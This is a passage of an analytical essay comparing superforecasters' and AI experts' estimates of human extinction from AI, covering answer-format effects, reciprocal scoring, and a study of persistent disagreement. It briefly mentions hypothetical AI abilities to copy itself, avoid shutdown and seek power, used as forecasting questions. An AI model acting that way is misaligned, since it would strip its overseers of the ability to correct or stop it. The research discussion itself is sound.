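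The lower answers are no more trustworthy than the higher ones. One in 15 million is about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Most of the graduates probably had no number in mind and made one up to fit the answer format.

It is unknown whether experts would do the same, because no published study appears to have given AI researchers or superforecasters both formats. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues admit that something similar might affect their respondents, but point out that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which makes it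 unlikely that the estimates would fall to tiny values.

The tournament's figures slightly support that optimism. The typical superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, without being given the odds of a lightning strike for comparison. But an effect much weaker than the one on the graduates would still matter. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become 1 in 33,000. When *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) raised the experiment, Connacher Murphy of the institute replied that the monthly panel included tests of framing and answer format, with results to follow. The institute does not seem to have published them yet.

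### Short-range accuracy

If good forecasters consistently gave higher or lower estimates of extinction than bad ones, that would be a reason to move towards the good forecasters' view. The tournament allows a direct test of this, because the same people answered questions about both 2024 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted them into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

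Despite this result, forecasters' accuracy could still be related to their risk estimates. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Luck in the accuracy scores also makes any real correlation look smaller. If half of the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.14. The resolved questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and skill at forecasting the other topics may have little to do with judging AI.

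The result rules out a strong link between forecasting accuracy and concern about human extinction from AI, so neither the worried nor the unworried are simply bad forecasters.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's peer-reviewed paper, reports a related pattern in which the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. That may be right, but a forecaster without this bias could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability, and expects this around 2050, should agree with everyone else's forecasts for 2024.

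### Predicting other people's answers

Because there would be no outcomes to score forecasts against, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. In both groups, the people who did this best gave much lower estimates of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | All members | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
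| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

The contrast was greater for extinction from any cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives 0.4% for the best fifth of superforecasters and 7% for the worst fifth. For experts, the corresponding figures are 1.1% and 32%. In the paper's interpretation, the people who plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best were the least worried.

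But a forecaster can score well at predicting other people's forecasts without understanding how they think. Suppose everyone assumes that others share their view, and the score depends on the error in percentage points. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so a participant who believes 0.1% would miss it by 0.28 points, while one who believes 20% would miss by almost 20. Because most answers were close to zero, people with low estimates would score better simply because their opinions were typical. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, as this explanation predicts. The same result would appear if those believers knew less about what others think, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

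So the method may reward conformity. Forecasters whose views are typical of the majority score highly even when the majority is wrong, as most superforecasters were about the AI benchmarks. Hadshar and the institute say there is some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but none yet that they do over decades. They also warn that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

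Language models show how far agreement can go without knowledge. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating a blend of what people have written. Any of these models could have predicted the others' answers to within a few points. (More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, rising from about 7% to 13% across the price range, which simple repetition doesn't explain.)

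### Looking for events that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for earlier outcomes to use in place of the one that is not yet known. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results.

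Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts in the field, were sceptical of the risk. The other eleven, all experts, were concerned about it. They came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and from the effective altruism community. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so neither group's median is an estimate of what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

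Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The initial median was 25% among participants concerned about AI risk and 0.10% among the others. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

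Lack of effort or understanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's summaries are also evidence against the idea that worried people score badly at predicting others because they don't understand the opposing arguments.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

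There is a limit to how far such questions can be expected to narrow disagreement, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate already equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates they would hold with and without the event. The study gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who would drop to 6.2% after an event with a 20% chance and rise to 29.7% without it, which still averages 25% when weighted by those chances. If a sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance, the sceptic's expected estimate doesn't change either, and the expected gap between them stays the same, provided the sceptic's estimate always remains the lower one. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the event is. The tournament's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators, so what happens by 2030 can't be counted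 on to settle their disagreement.

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, which the concerned group expected by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

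The two groups based those dates on different starting assumptions. The sceptics presumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. No benchmark result tests either assumption, though a demonstration of an AI seeking power would have made many of the sceptics more concerned.

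### Superforecasters' record and experts' knowledge

The case for the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate rests on their general accuracy, which mostly concerns political and economic events within a year. That record shows that they weigh evidence well and avoid common errors, but not that they can tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 3%. Testing that would require about 200 independent possible events of the same kind. If each had a 3% chance of happening, three or more would happen about 94% of the time, compared with about 4% of the time if the chance was 0.38%. The tournament has resolved 38 questions, few of which resemble extinction.

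A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, both of which had done well in a recent contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that this was a tiny, hand-picked sample.

AI experts can cite the benchmarks in support of their higher extinction estimates, since they underestimated progress by less than superforecasters did. The survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters would have worried more if they had foreseen how fast AI would advance, but that this explains only part of the gap. When asked to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate assuming AGI by 2070 was therefore still half the 2% that the experts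 gave without that assumption.

The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. The tournament's teams argued about whether an AI could reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to, and whether better AI would also mean better defences. These questions are partly about biology, war and politics, in which people who build language models have no special training. Someone who forecasts test scores accurately knows about what AI can do, but extinction also depends on much else.

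Superforecasters give low probabilities of extinction from AI, but they think serious harm is likely. On the monthly panel in 2026, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Unlike a forecast of extinction, this forecast can be scored. If such an event happens, superforecasters and experts both give a 50% chance that it will happen by 2035.

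### Who becomes an expert

People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it, so a survey of safety researchers will find a high estimate whatever the true risk is. This selection effect is a good reason not to treat the 20% estimate from the 2024 study as the view of the best-informed people. But it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong, since people may enter the field because the arguments are sound.

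Surveying machine-learning researchers in general avoids most of that problem, but their estimates may be less considered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The finding that researchers who had thought more about the risk gave higher estimates doesn't settle whether bias or lack of thought affects estimates more, because thinking about the risk may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to think about it.

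Temperament probably influences the estimates of both the sceptics and the concerned. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A shared belief that civilisation is fragile could explain this pattern, as could a gloomy disposition, but knowledge of AI can't. In the 2024 study, the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and early readers of the report guessed that the concerned participants were more open to unusual ideas. Each group had only eleven people, so these observations are just impressions.

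The two camps agreed more on what to do than on the probability. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the various risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, superforecasters also divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet working on any of the risks, and only in that exercise did they put nuclear war first. Several sceptics in the 2024 study said they regarded even a 1% chance of catastrophe as high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.
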